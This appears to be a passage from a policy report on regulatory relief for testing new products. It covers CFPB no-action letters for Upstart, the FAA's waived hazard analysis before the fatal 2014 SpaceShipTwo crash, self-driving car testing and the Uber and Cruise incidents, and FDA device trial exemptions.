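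In May 2022 the CFPB called the programmes ineffective, and let both policies expire on 30 September. It said they had not achieved their aim of promoting innovation that benefits consumers and had fallen short on transparency and public participation. The community banks' trade association, ICBA (2022), had supported them as a framework that fostered innovation.

The CFPB reissued both policies on 10 January 2025 with conditions based on its experience with the two firms. Under the sandbox policy, it would invite an applicant's competitors to apply and would not approve only one firm. It would publish applications for 60 days of comment, and firms could not advertise an approval. The CFPB noted that Upstart had gone public within weeks of its second letter and that outsiders seemed to have taken the first as an endorsement.

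These conditions make favouritism less likely, but they could exclude a firm with a truly new product. The firm would have to reveal its idea to competitors and then hope that one of them also applied.

The two policies had little time to be tested. On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists both policies among them. The agency said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" while it reviewed its guidance. A 2026 proposal would create AI Innovation Labs at financial regulators, which could again give firms a way to seek relief.

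In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to state that the Act does not cover disparate impact. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement. The amendment took effect on 21 July, and the National Fair Housing Alliance and others are challenging it in court. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until January 2027. One of the plaintiffs, BLDS, was part of the team that monitored Upstart.

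Upstart had to test its model and report to the CFPB to be protected from federal action over unintended disparities. For now, every lender has much the same protection from the CFPB without doing either. Disparate impact liability survives under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws (Mondaq, 2026), but the Fair Housing Act does little for most people who want an unsecured personal loan.

### Should this immunity be available?

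The best argument for relief is that strict enforcement may preserve a system that already disadvantages the people the rule is meant to protect. The CFPB estimated that 26 million Americans had no credit history and another 19 million had too little history, or history too old, for most models to score. A cautious lender facing an unclear legal test could keep using conventional scores and rejecting these people. The letters encouraged Upstart to try an alternative and gave the CFPB regular data about it.

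However, victims of this kind of discrimination can rarely detect it. A rejected applicant sees one refusal, whereas finding a disparity takes data on thousands of applications. The right to sue is therefore a poor substitute for a regulator that can demand the data and act on it. Testing does not replace enforcement either, because somebody must be able to make the lender respond to the results. A thorough test also did not require immunity. Upstart opened its model to Relman Colfax under an agreement with two advocacy groups, which could not protect it from regulators.

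The case against immunity is stronger, at least for relief as broad as Upstart's. Legal uncertainty is a good reason to clarify the test, and in the final report Upstart, the advocacy groups and the monitor jointly asked regulators to do so. A regulator could specify which disparities require a search for alternatives and how much accuracy a lender must be willing to lose. It could also promise not to penalise unintended disparities that a lender finds, reports and corrects. Regulation B already has provisions on self-testing and self-correction (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Relief need not cover intentional discrimination, because a lender can test its model without discriminating on purpose.

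## SpaceShipTwo: a waived hazard analysis and a fatal test flight

Upstart had to analyse its model and report the results in return for its no-action letters. By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and commercial spaceflight, excused the builder of SpaceShipTwo, an experimental rocket plane, from part of the safety analysis and relied on the builder's other precautions.

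Scaled Composites was developing SpaceShipTwo for Virgin Galactic, which planned to sell trips to the edge of space. A carrier aircraft, WhiteKnightTwo, released the vehicle at about 46,000 feet, where it fired its rocket and climbed almost vertically. On its fourth powered flight, on 31 October 2014, SpaceShipTwo broke up over California's Mojave Desert. The copilot, Michael Alsbury, died, and the pilot, Peter Siebold, was seriously injured.

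### The permit and its hazard analysis

In the United States, a firm can test a reusable suborbital rocket under a one-year experimental permit. The permit rules are meant to protect the public, not the people on board, because Congress has restricted the FAA from regulating occupant safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* notes that this restriction, known as the "learning period", now runs to 2028, although the FAA had said it was ready for it to end.

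A permit holder must carry out a hazard analysis. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) sets out the main steps:

1. Identify each hazard, including those that result from equipment failures, software errors, human errors, design flaws and inadequate procedures.
2. Estimate how likely and how serious each hazard is before taking any precautions.
3. Reduce the risk through design, safety devices, warnings, or procedures and training, until any condition that could kill or seriously injure the public is "extremely remote".
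4. Show through test data, inspections or analysis that the precautions achieve this.

Training therefore counts as a precaution, but the firm has to show that the training is enough. The FAA's *Hazard Analyses for the Launch or Reentry of a Reusable Suborbital Rocket* (2007) describes one acceptable approach and allows others that meet the same objectives.

### The waiver of July 2013

The FAA granted Scaled's permit in May 2012 and renewed it a year later. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2015), which investigated the accident, the FAA then reviewed the hazard analysis again and concluded that it did not meet the requirements on software and human error. In July 2013, the FAA waived those requirements instead of asking Scaled to correct the analysis.

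Scaled did not request the waiver and had no say in it, except to identify proprietary information that the FAA should not publish. According to The Space Review's *A failure of foresight and oversight*, an FAA employee told investigators that the agency's lawyers treated a deficient application as "an implicit application for a waiver", though staff disagreed. One drawback of the lawyers' approach is that nobody has to explain why the firm cannot follow the rule.

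The FAA may waive a permit requirement only if the waiver is in the public interest and will not jeopardise public health and safety, the safety of property, national security or foreign policy interests. In its Federal Register notice (2013), the FAA dealt with national security in two sentences. It found the waiver was in the public interest because the flights would promote economic growth, new technology and space tourism, but one could say the same of almost any commercial rocket test. The decision therefore depended on public safety.

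The FAA explained that Scaled had not listed human or software error as causes of hazards because it believed its precautions would prevent those hazards. This reverses the order in the regulation, which requires a firm to assess each hazard before taking credit for any precautions. The FAA still accepted the precautions as compensating measures.

| Compensating measure | The FAA's reasoning |
|---|---|
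| Training | Pilots generally have at least 1,500 hours of flight time. They practise in a simulator that runs 1.4 times faster than real flight, in WhiteKnightTwo and in an aerobatic aircraft |
| Incremental testing | Scaled starts with glides, moves on to powered flights and varies one parameter at a time |
| Two chase planes | Their pilots can see external faults and report them by radio |
| Two pilots | Each can check the other, correct mistakes and take over if necessary |
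| One-year term | Errors have little time to accumulate |
| Remote area | About 450 people live in the 140 square miles set aside for the powered climb |
| Wings | The pilots can steer away from populated areas |

Scaled was already taking all these measures, so the FAA gained no new protection in return for the waiver. The notice describes them in detail but does not estimate how often trained pilots still make mistakes or identify which mistakes could destroy the vehicle.

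Flying over a remote area is the strongest item on the list because, like a cap on customer numbers, it protects people even from failures that nobody foresaw. Wings help only while the vehicle is intact and under control.

### Two seconds after Mach 0.8

SpaceShipTwo's twin tail booms could swing up 60 degrees to slow and stabilize the vehicle as it fell back into the atmosphere. Locks held the tail down during the climb. Unlocking it near the speed of sound (Mach 1) would be catastrophic, because the air pushed the tail up harder than its actuators could resist. It would also be catastrophic if the tail stayed locked during re-entry. Scaled therefore told the copilot to unlock it at Mach 1.4, during the climb, so that the crew would discover a jammed lock while they could still abort safely.

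Scaled had protected the vehicle well against a pilot unlocking the tail too late. A warning appeared at Mach 1.5, and the crew had to shut down the motor if the tail was still locked at Mach 1.8. The handle also had to move sideways before it would move down, so a pilot could not easily unlock the tail by accident. But nothing prevented a pilot from deliberately unlocking it too early.

Alsbury called out Mach 0.8, as planned, and unlocked the tail about two seconds later. The vehicle would have needed about 15 seconds to accelerate from Mach 0.8 to Mach 1.4. The tail rose while the rocket was still firing, and the vehicle broke apart.

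Investigators never established why he did it. They thought stress contributed, because he was performing memorised tasks under time pressure, with vibration and forces he had not experienced in the vehicle for 18 months. He may also have been anxious to avoid an abort.

Scaled recognised in its analysis that an unintended raising of the tail during the climb would be catastrophic, but wrongly concluded that several independent systems would have to fail first. Leaving out human error in this way can make a dangerous design look extremely safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two independent faults have to coincide and each occurs on one flight in 1,000. The calculated risk is one in a million. If a pilot can produce the same result alone, and does so on one flight in 500, the real risk is 2,000 times higher.

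Terry Hardy, a safety consultant to the FAA, told investigators he was concerned that Scaled could skip documenting its precautions against a failure if the calculated risk was low enough, even though the vehicle had little or no flight experience to support the calculation.

Some people at Scaled knew about the danger of unlocking early. An investigator said the danger was mentioned in one email and in a presentation three years before the accident, according to Scientific American's *Deadly SpaceShipTwo Crash Caused by Co-Pilot Error* (2015). But Scaled did not explain it clearly in the pilots' manuals, and the NTSB found that the company had not made sure its test pilots understood the risk.

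### How the compensating measures performed

The simulator could not reproduce the vibration and forces of powered flight. The FAA had acknowledged in its notice that the simulator did not always mimic real conditions, and had counted on WhiteKnightTwo to make up for this. But pilots used that aircraft to practise SpaceShipTwo's approach to landing, and Alsbury made his mistake under rocket power.

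The two pilots did not check each other's actions at the crucial moment. Scaled had decided that the climb was too fast for a conventional checklist, or for one pilot to call out each step and the other to confirm it. Siebold told investigators that he did not know Alsbury had unlocked the tail. The crews of the chase planes could not have spotted the problem and radioed a warning in the few seconds available.

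The FAA had also said that Scaled varied one parameter at a time. Yet the fourth powered flight used a new rocket fuel and had a planned burn of 38 seconds, twice as long as on earlier flights. It was also the first on which the copilot had to unlock the tail during the powered climb. Scaled may have had good reasons to combine these changes, but the flight is hard to reconcile with the FAA's description.

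The waiver had a one-year term, but the FAA waived the same requirements again in May and October 2014, the last time only weeks or days before the accident. A time limit gives little protection if officials can renew a waiver without checking how the test has gone. A short term was also poorly suited to this problem, because the gap in the analysis existed from the start.

The remote area worked better as a safeguard. The falling wreckage injured nobody, but the Los Angeles Times' *Pieces of falling spaceship barely missed people, new evidence shows* (2015) describes how close it came. The cockpit section hit the edge of a road where two trucks had passed each other seconds before, and one driver said debris landed 30 or 40 feet behind his truck. A detour had made the road busier than usual, and a count of residents per square mile would not include that traffic. Lighter pieces fell up to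 33 miles away, and students at a high school found about a dozen of them, the largest three feet by two.

### What the accident board found

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Scaled's "failure to consider and protect against" the possibility that a single human error could be catastrophic. Its investigators had first proposed a statement centred on Alsbury's action, with Scaled's failure as a contributing cause, but chairman Christopher Hart wanted more emphasis on the failure to guard against mistakes. Board member Robert Sumwalt said engineers would not accept a mechanical system that could fail at a single point and asked, "So why would a single point human failure be acceptable?", according to SpaceNews.

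The board also criticised the FAA, whose evaluations of the 2012 application and the 2013 renewal had missed the gap in the hazard analysis. When the agency issued the waivers, it did not verify that Scaled was carrying out the compensating measures or assess whether they would protect against a catastrophic human error. It also did not determine whether the other measures, such as the remote area, were enough to keep the public safe.

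The review deadline was part of the problem. The law gave the FAA 120 days to review a permit application, and staff felt pressure to approve applications within that time. The FAA could pause a review to get more information but did not do so for Scaled's initial or renewal applications, according to SpaceNews's account of the board's final report. A deadline is more dangerous under deemed approval, which some US proposals for AI include, because an application is then approved automatically if the review isn't finished in time.

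Managers also filtered the questions technical staff wanted to ask Scaled, often deleting those that did not seem relevant to public safety. They wanted to avoid burdening companies, and the FAA's mandate covered only public safety. But the board pointed out that the line between public safety and crew safety is not always clear, since one feature of a vehicle can affect both. An engineer could hardly tell whether a question about the tail locks concerned public safety until Scaled had answered it.

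Thomas Martin, an FAA safety engineer, recalled one senior official's view that Scaled did not really need to meet the regulations because Mojave was "in the middle of nowhere". The FAA responded to such criticism by saying that it issues permits only when it is fully confident that an operator can protect the uninvolved public.

### Did the waiver cause the accident?

The NTSB did not name the waiver as the probable cause. Scaled had already built the vehicle and submitted the defective analysis, and the FAA had approved it twice, before anyone at the agency proposed a waiver. The FAA's prediction also came true under the legal test, which does not mention the crew, because the accident killed no member of the public.

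Refusing the waiver might still have saved Alsbury. Scaled would have had to list the human errors that could create hazards, and some of its engineers already knew about this one. After the accident, Virgin Galactic showed that a remedy was practical by adding a mechanism that stops pilots from unlocking the tail at the wrong time and introducing the spoken cross-checks that Scaled had thought impractical.

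Even without the waiver, Scaled might have listed early unlocking as a hazard and named training as the precaution. The regulation required it to verify only that the risk to the public was low enough, and the FAA had little power to demand more to protect the crew. Changing a finished vehicle would also have been difficult and expensive. The waiver removed a chance to discover the danger, but nobody can know whether Scaled would have acted on it.

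Test pilots can knowingly accept a risk only if somebody has identified it and told them. There is good reason to let them fly experimental vehicles, since they arguably accept such risks and test flights are meant to reveal what an analysis misses. But this doesn't justify leaving out of the analysis a danger that some of their colleagues already know about.

### Waiving the means of judging the waiver

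The FAA's reasoning would have been flawed even if the flight had gone well. To grant the waiver, the FAA had to decide whether the compensating measures made up for the missing analysis of human and software error. But that analysis was how it would have found out which errors were dangerous and whether training, a second pilot or anything else would prevent them. Without it, the FAA could not tell whether the measures were enough.

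Waiving most safety rules does not create this problem. If the FAA waived a rule requiring a warning light, Scaled could install an automatic lock instead, and the hazard analysis would show whether the lock was at least as good. But the hazard analysis identifies risks rather than reducing them, and a regulator can replace a requirement like that only with another way of getting the same information.

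Experience is one possible substitute, but SpaceShipTwo had completed only three powered flights before the accident. A vehicle with a one-in-three chance of crashing on each flight would still complete three flights safely about 30% of the time. The earlier flights also revealed little about this task, because on two of them the copilot unlocked the tail around the time the motor stopped, and on the other the crew did not use it.

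A more serious objection is that a full analysis might have missed the danger too, since a company can list only the errors it thinks of. Cory Bird, a vice-president of Scaled, told investigators that people there never imagined a pilot would unlock the tail too soon. But an analysis depends less on imagination if analysts consider what happens when the crew does each task early, late or not at all, and Scaled had already worked out the consequences of unlocking late.

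The FAA could still have been flexible by accepting a shorter analysis that covered only the tasks in the powered climb, or by letting Scaled continue glide flights while it finished the analysis.

### The recommendations on waivers

Eight of the NTSB's ten recommendations went to the FAA, and three of these concerned waivers. Before waiving the human-error analysis, the FAA should have a process for determining whether the applicant has shown that its existing measures are adequate. After granting any safety-related waiver, it should confirm that the firm is carrying out the measures and work with the firm to determine how well they protect against catastrophic hazards. The board also wanted clearer guidance for staff on evaluating waivers, and direct communication between staff and applicants.

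These changes would make a careless waiver less likely, but the FAA could still waive the analysis. An applicant would also struggle to show that its measures are adequate without doing much of the analysis it wants to avoid, so there might be little left to waive if the FAA applied the recommendation strictly.

The FAA promised to respond within 90 days, according to *FAA Will Respond to NTSB's SpaceShipTwo Report Within 90 Days*. The board said it was encouraged by the agency's progress on a formal safety management system, which had not existed when Scaled first applied. Testifying to Congress for the NTSB, DeLisi (2018) summarised the SpaceShipTwo recommendations in *State of Aviation Safety* but did not say whether the FAA had carried them out, and it remains unclear what happened to those on waivers. In May 2025 the Code of Federal Regulations still required permit holders to identify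 hazards from software and human errors.

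## Self-driving cars: testing on public roads in Arizona and California

Companies test self-driving cars on streets full of people who have nothing to do with the test, whereas SpaceShipTwo flew over thinly populated desert. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles, while the states regulate drivers. No federal standard covered software that replaced the driver, so each state had to choose its own conditions for testing it.

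### An invitation and a permit

In August 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed an executive order telling state agencies to support the testing of self-driving cars. According to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, a licensed driver authorised by the company had to monitor and operate the car, but the company did not have to apply for permission. GBH's *Arizona Governor Helped Make State 'Wild West' for Driverless Cars* (2018) reports that Ducey worked to attract Uber from California. Uber moved test cars to Arizona in December 2016, after a dispute over California's permit. In its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), the Arizona Department of Transportation advertised the lack of special permits as part of the state's appeal.

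California adopted testing rules in 2014. Besides crashes, companies had to report disengagements, in which the software hands control to the human or the human takes over. The table shows how the two states differed in spring 2018, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Requirement | Arizona | California |
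|---|---|---|
| Permission to test with an operator in the car | None | Permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
| Special training for operators | None | Required |
| Earlier tests in controlled conditions | None | Required |
| Crash reports | Same as for any car | Required |
| Disengagement reports | None | Required every year |
| Testing with nobody in the car | Written statement that the car meets basic requirements | Separate permit with stricter conditions |

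Arizona did not waive any rules for Uber. Traffic law and federal vehicle standards still applied, but they were written for cars with human drivers and barely covered how to test a system that replaces the driver.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with an operator behind the wheel. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The car could have stopped in less than half that distance, even within the limits Uber had set on its braking.

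| Seconds before impact | The software's classification | Its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
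| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software predicted the object's path without using its previous positions, so it never detected that one object was moving steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

When the software detected the emergency, it waited one second, as Uber had programmed it to do, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. It gave the operator no warning during that second. By the end of it, the permitted level of braking could no longer prevent a collision. In that situation, Uber's design called for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

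The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so its results may be too favourable, but a British research organisation got similar results on a test track with the same car model and a crash dummy.

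After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on which system's commands should take priority. Uber's system and Volvo's could then run together, so Uber probably had not needed to choose between them before the crash.

### The operator as the last safeguard

With both forms of emergency braking restricted or switched off, the woman's safety depended on the operator. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

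People tend to stop watching a machine that rarely fails, a problem known as automation complacency. The operator had already completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let the company run more cars.

Uber knew that operators used their phones. In the ten months or so to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and fired nine. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

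The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The other contributing factors the board listed were the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

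Uber's operators routinely encountered people crossing the road outside crosswalks, and the company trained them to handle this. Like the builder of SpaceShipTwo, Uber relied on training to control a hazard that its design did not handle. Uber's failure is harder to excuse than the builder's because Uber had seen the hazard many times.

### Would a permit have prevented the crash?

The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing. Each application would explain how the company planned to manage the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and a group of experts would review it. The board also wanted NHTSA to make its voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them. At the time, only 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 held California permits to test with an operator.

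Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, after the company had already stopped. But Arizona did not change its requirements, and the board noted in November 2019 that other developers could still test the way Uber had. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona* records that the legislature put much of the governor's 2018 order into law in 2021.

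California's permit system might not have prevented the crash either. Uber was also testing in San Francisco, and its whole fleet of these Volvos used the same self-driving system. The permit process had evidently not stopped a company with these weaknesses from testing, and a permit is useful only if the reviewer asks about the right risks.

Pennsylvania's guidance, published four months after the crash, came closer. It asked companies how they would deal with operator fatigue and inattention. Anyone testing above 25 mph had to use a second operator or give a single operator enhanced training. Companies did not have to apply for a permit, but all six testing in the state did, partly because they valued official approval. The state asked all six for more information before granting their permits.

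A company could improve the figures in its disengagement reports by making the software slower to hand over control, which might be more dangerous. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department dropped these reports in its 2026 rules because they gave no meaningful safety insight. Companies must now report a takeover only if the operator was responding to a malfunction or degradation that stopped the system from driving reliably.

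This no longer penalises cautious operators, but it gives companies more room to decide what counts. Uber's system reported no failure on the night of the crash. If the operator had grabbed the wheel in time, the company could have argued that nothing had malfunctioned.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi and fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. It braked, ran her over and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet, causing severe injuries. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but the car's sensors had failed to detect that she was underneath.

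Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told officials. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials the next day. Executives were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed the taxi for the first collision. The staff who briefed officials planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

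| Audience | What Cruise provided |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | An interrupted video on 3 October and a full copy later that day. Written reports on 3 and 11 October omitted the dragging, and one on 3 November included it |
| California DMV | An interrupted video on 3 October and a full copy ten days later |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video on 3 October, with a discussion of the dragging |
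| Journalists | A shorter video that ended before the taxi hit the woman |

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permission to operate driverless cars, saying it had learned of the dragging only from another agency. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to Newsday.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead the regulators, but it had not interviewed them. Legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included General Motors and that the report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

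Cruise later accepted responsibility for a more serious charge, providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years. It also paid NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* also reports a $112,500 fine from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing companies and driverless passenger services. These sums are small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing permission to operate in California probably hurt Cruise more.

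### What a broken reporting duty achieved

NHTSA could punish the omission under a standing order it issued in 2021, which requires named companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving systems or advanced driver assistance. The *Consent Order*, NHTSA's 2024 settlement with Cruise, describes the version in force at the time of the crash. Companies had to report a crash within one day, send an update on the tenth day, and report any important new information by the middle of the following month. They also had to describe events before, during and after the crash.

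The order mattered because it covered what the car did after the crash, which the company's own data showed best. The public would have known about the crash itself without the order, because firefighters found the woman under the car. The order specifically required "post-crash details", so leaving out the dragging was a violation even if every sentence in the report was true. Without a duty to report, NHTSA would have found it much harder to penalise a company for staying silent.

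Cruise also reviewed its earlier reports and added details to four of them. The settlement required the company to send NHTSA regular information for at least two years about its mileage, software updates, known traffic violations and the benchmarks it used to judge safety.

But Cruise's written reports omitted the dragging for a month, and officials learned about it sooner from the video and from each other. Companies should therefore have to submit the video and sensor data along with their own account. Sending the evidence to several agencies also helps, because a company is less likely to omit the same information from every submission.

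NHTSA relaxed the standing order in June 2025. Companies got five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer had to report minor damage. A longer deadline may produce more complete reports, though lack of time was not Cruise's main problem. It also means regulators have to wait longer before they can ask whether other cars have the same fault.

California has moved in the opposite direction. Rules it adopted in April 2026 require companies to report miles travelled, system failures, hard braking and cases where a driverless car gets stuck, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Police can also notify a company when its car breaks a traffic law. The company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty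 Deployment* (2026).

The rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations or speeds, or keep its cars off the road in bad weather. These partial limits make the power to stop a test more useful. An official who suspects a problem on wet roads may hesitate to halt all of a company's testing, but could ban its cars from driving in the rain while engineers investigate.

Companies must test with an operator and then without one before they apply to launch a commercial service. Each stage requires 50,000 miles of testing for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. Testing over these distances can reveal basic incompetence but provides little evidence about rare accidents. The San Francisco crash was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, a hundred times the minimum for a car. Much therefore depends on the other new requirement, a safety case, in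 which the company presents its argument and evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

### Federal exemptions for unusual vehicles

A self-driving vehicle may break federal standards if it lacks equipment that only a human driver needs, such as mirrors. Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations lets NHTSA grant a temporary exemption on one of four grounds. On the first, the manufacturer must show that a new safety feature is at least as safe as the standard. On the second, it must show that the whole vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. The third, for low-emission vehicles, requires only that the exemption does not unreasonably lower safety. The fourth is for small manufacturers in financial difficulty. Exemptions on the first three grounds last up to two years, can be renewed, and cover at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months.

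In 2020 NHTSA exempted a small delivery robot made by Nuro from requirements such as mirrors and a windscreen. The robot carries only groceries, so it has no driver to use mirrors and no occupants for a windscreen to protect. Nuro applied under the exemption for low-emission vehicles, so it did not have to meet the strict test of equivalent safety. But NHTSA required it to report on the robot's operation and to contact the communities where it would be used.

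A statute sets the cap and the time limit on these exemptions, so NHTSA cannot raise the cap on its own. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2017 that would have raised it in stages to 100,000 vehicles, but the bill never became law. In 2025, NHTSA announced a simpler application process and said it expected to decide most requests in months instead of years.

Part 555 is weak because it applies only when a vehicle does not meet an existing federal standard. Uber's Volvo met all the standards, which did not cover its self-driving software or require the emergency braking that Uber switched off. Uber therefore needed no federal approval to drive an SUV with unproven software through Tempe at 45 mph, while a slow delivery robot needed approval because it had no mirrors.

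### Did light rules make the cars safer?

Developers argue that light rules allow more testing, which makes cars safer and eventually saves lives. Ducey's chief of staff made a similar case after the Tempe crash, saying it had not been wrong to allow testing before the state had answers to some of its questions, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

Arizona did get some kinds of testing sooner. Digital Journal reported in March 2018 that 600 self-driving cars were on the state's roads, and that Waymo, Google's sister company, was already running some with nobody behind the wheel. In California, Waymo had a permit to test without a driver by early 2019 but had not started by the time of the NTSB's report. Requiring permits did not drive the industry away from California, where 62 companies had permission to test.

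The best evidence that the cars became safer is a 2025 study by Waymo researchers. It compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with human crash rates in the same cities, adjusted for where the cars drove. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo's crash data came from reports under the standing order, so the industry's strongest safety claim depends on mandatory reporting that some developers might prefer to avoid.

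The comparison has limits. Waymo's own employees made it, and they had to estimate how many human crashes never reach the police. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Serious crashes were also rare, so the margin of error for them is wide. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so 56.7 million miles is too few to show much about deaths.

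Even if Waymo's cars are as safe as these figures suggest, light rules may not be the reason, because Waymo developed the cars under both Arizona's rules and California's. Waymo and Uber also tested under the same rules in Arizona, with very different results, so public safety there depended heavily on which company was testing. The figures come from a mature service, so they do not show that early tests were safe.

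### People who never agreed to the test

Pedestrians cannot opt out of encountering self-driving cars the way passengers can opt out of riding in them. Uber was not carrying passengers in its self-driving tests at the time of the Tempe crash, so nearly everyone it put at risk was a bystander. Medical researchers normally need participants' consent, and Singapore's financial sandbox requires firms to warn their customers. Neither approach works on a public road, because a company cannot find everyone who might cross in front of its cars.

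Ordinary drivers do not ask bystanders for consent either. People accept learner drivers on the road if someone qualified supervises them. A reasonable standard is therefore that a test should expose bystanders to no more danger than ordinary traffic does.

A developer cannot prove at the start that its software meets this standard, since it needs the test to find out. But the test as a whole can meet the standard if other safeguards make up for the software's mistakes. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention, left Volvo's emergency braking on and drove no faster than 25 mph. With these precautions, the car could avoid killing a pedestrian even if the software misclassified her.

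Removing the operator removes one of these safeguards, which is a good reason to require evidence from supervised testing first. Bystanders cannot negotiate compensation in advance, so somebody has to ensure that the company can pay. California requires companies to show, before they test, that they can cover $5 million in damages.

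## Clinical trials: unapproved treatments, fixed duties to patients

Medical researchers can ask patients for consent before testing a product on them, which a car company cannot do with pedestrians. They also work under one of the older written exemptions for testing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed trials of unapproved medical devices under Part 812 of its regulations since 1980.

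### What the device exemption lifts

A company normally needs FDA approval before it can sell a high-risk device, and it needs evidence from patients to get that approval. An investigational device exemption lets the company supply the unapproved device for a trial to gather that evidence. The July 2026 text of *Investigational Device Exemptions* in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of federal regulations, lists the rules that the exemption lifts. Most of these rules have a counterpart that applies during a high-risk trial.

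| Lifted | Applies during the trial |
|---|---|
| Premarket approval or notification | Approval of the trial by an ethics board and the FDA |
| Performance standards | A protocol, a risk analysis and a monitoring plan |
| Most manufacturing rules | Design controls, if they apply to the device |
| Ordinary labelling law | A label that calls the device investigational and describes its hazards |
| Ordinary records and reports | Trial records and reports of unexpected harm |
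| Registration and listing | No counterpart |

Patients must also give informed consent. The company may not promote the device, claim that it is safe or effective, or charge more than it needs to recover its costs. A similar ban on promotion might have prevented the CFPB's dispute with Payactiv over statements that implied an endorsement.

Relaxing most manufacturing rules makes sense, as does keeping design controls, which require a company to analyse risks and test whether the design meets its requirements. A company building 20 prototypes by hand has little use for factory procedures, but a design flaw could injure all 20 patients. Design controls serve much the same purpose as the hazard analysis that the FAA waived for SpaceShipTwo. A technical amendment in the Federal Register in December 2025 updated the cross-reference to these controls but kept the duty to follow them.

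A doctor has ten working days to tell the company and the ethics board about serious harm that the trial plan did not anticipate. The company then has ten working days to tell the FDA, so the FDA may hear of an injury four weeks after the doctor does. If the company decides that the risk to patients is unreasonable, it must stop the affected trials within five working days of that decision and within 15 working days of first hearing about the harm. The FDA can withdraw its approval, and it doesn't have to wait for a hearing if the danger is serious enough. Its staff can also inspect and copy the trial's records.

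The FDA can waive a requirement of Part 812 only if the statute does not impose it and it is "unnecessary to protect the rights, safety, or welfare of human subjects". Officials applying this test must consider the people most exposed to the product, whereas the FAA's test for waivers did not mention SpaceShipTwo's crew.

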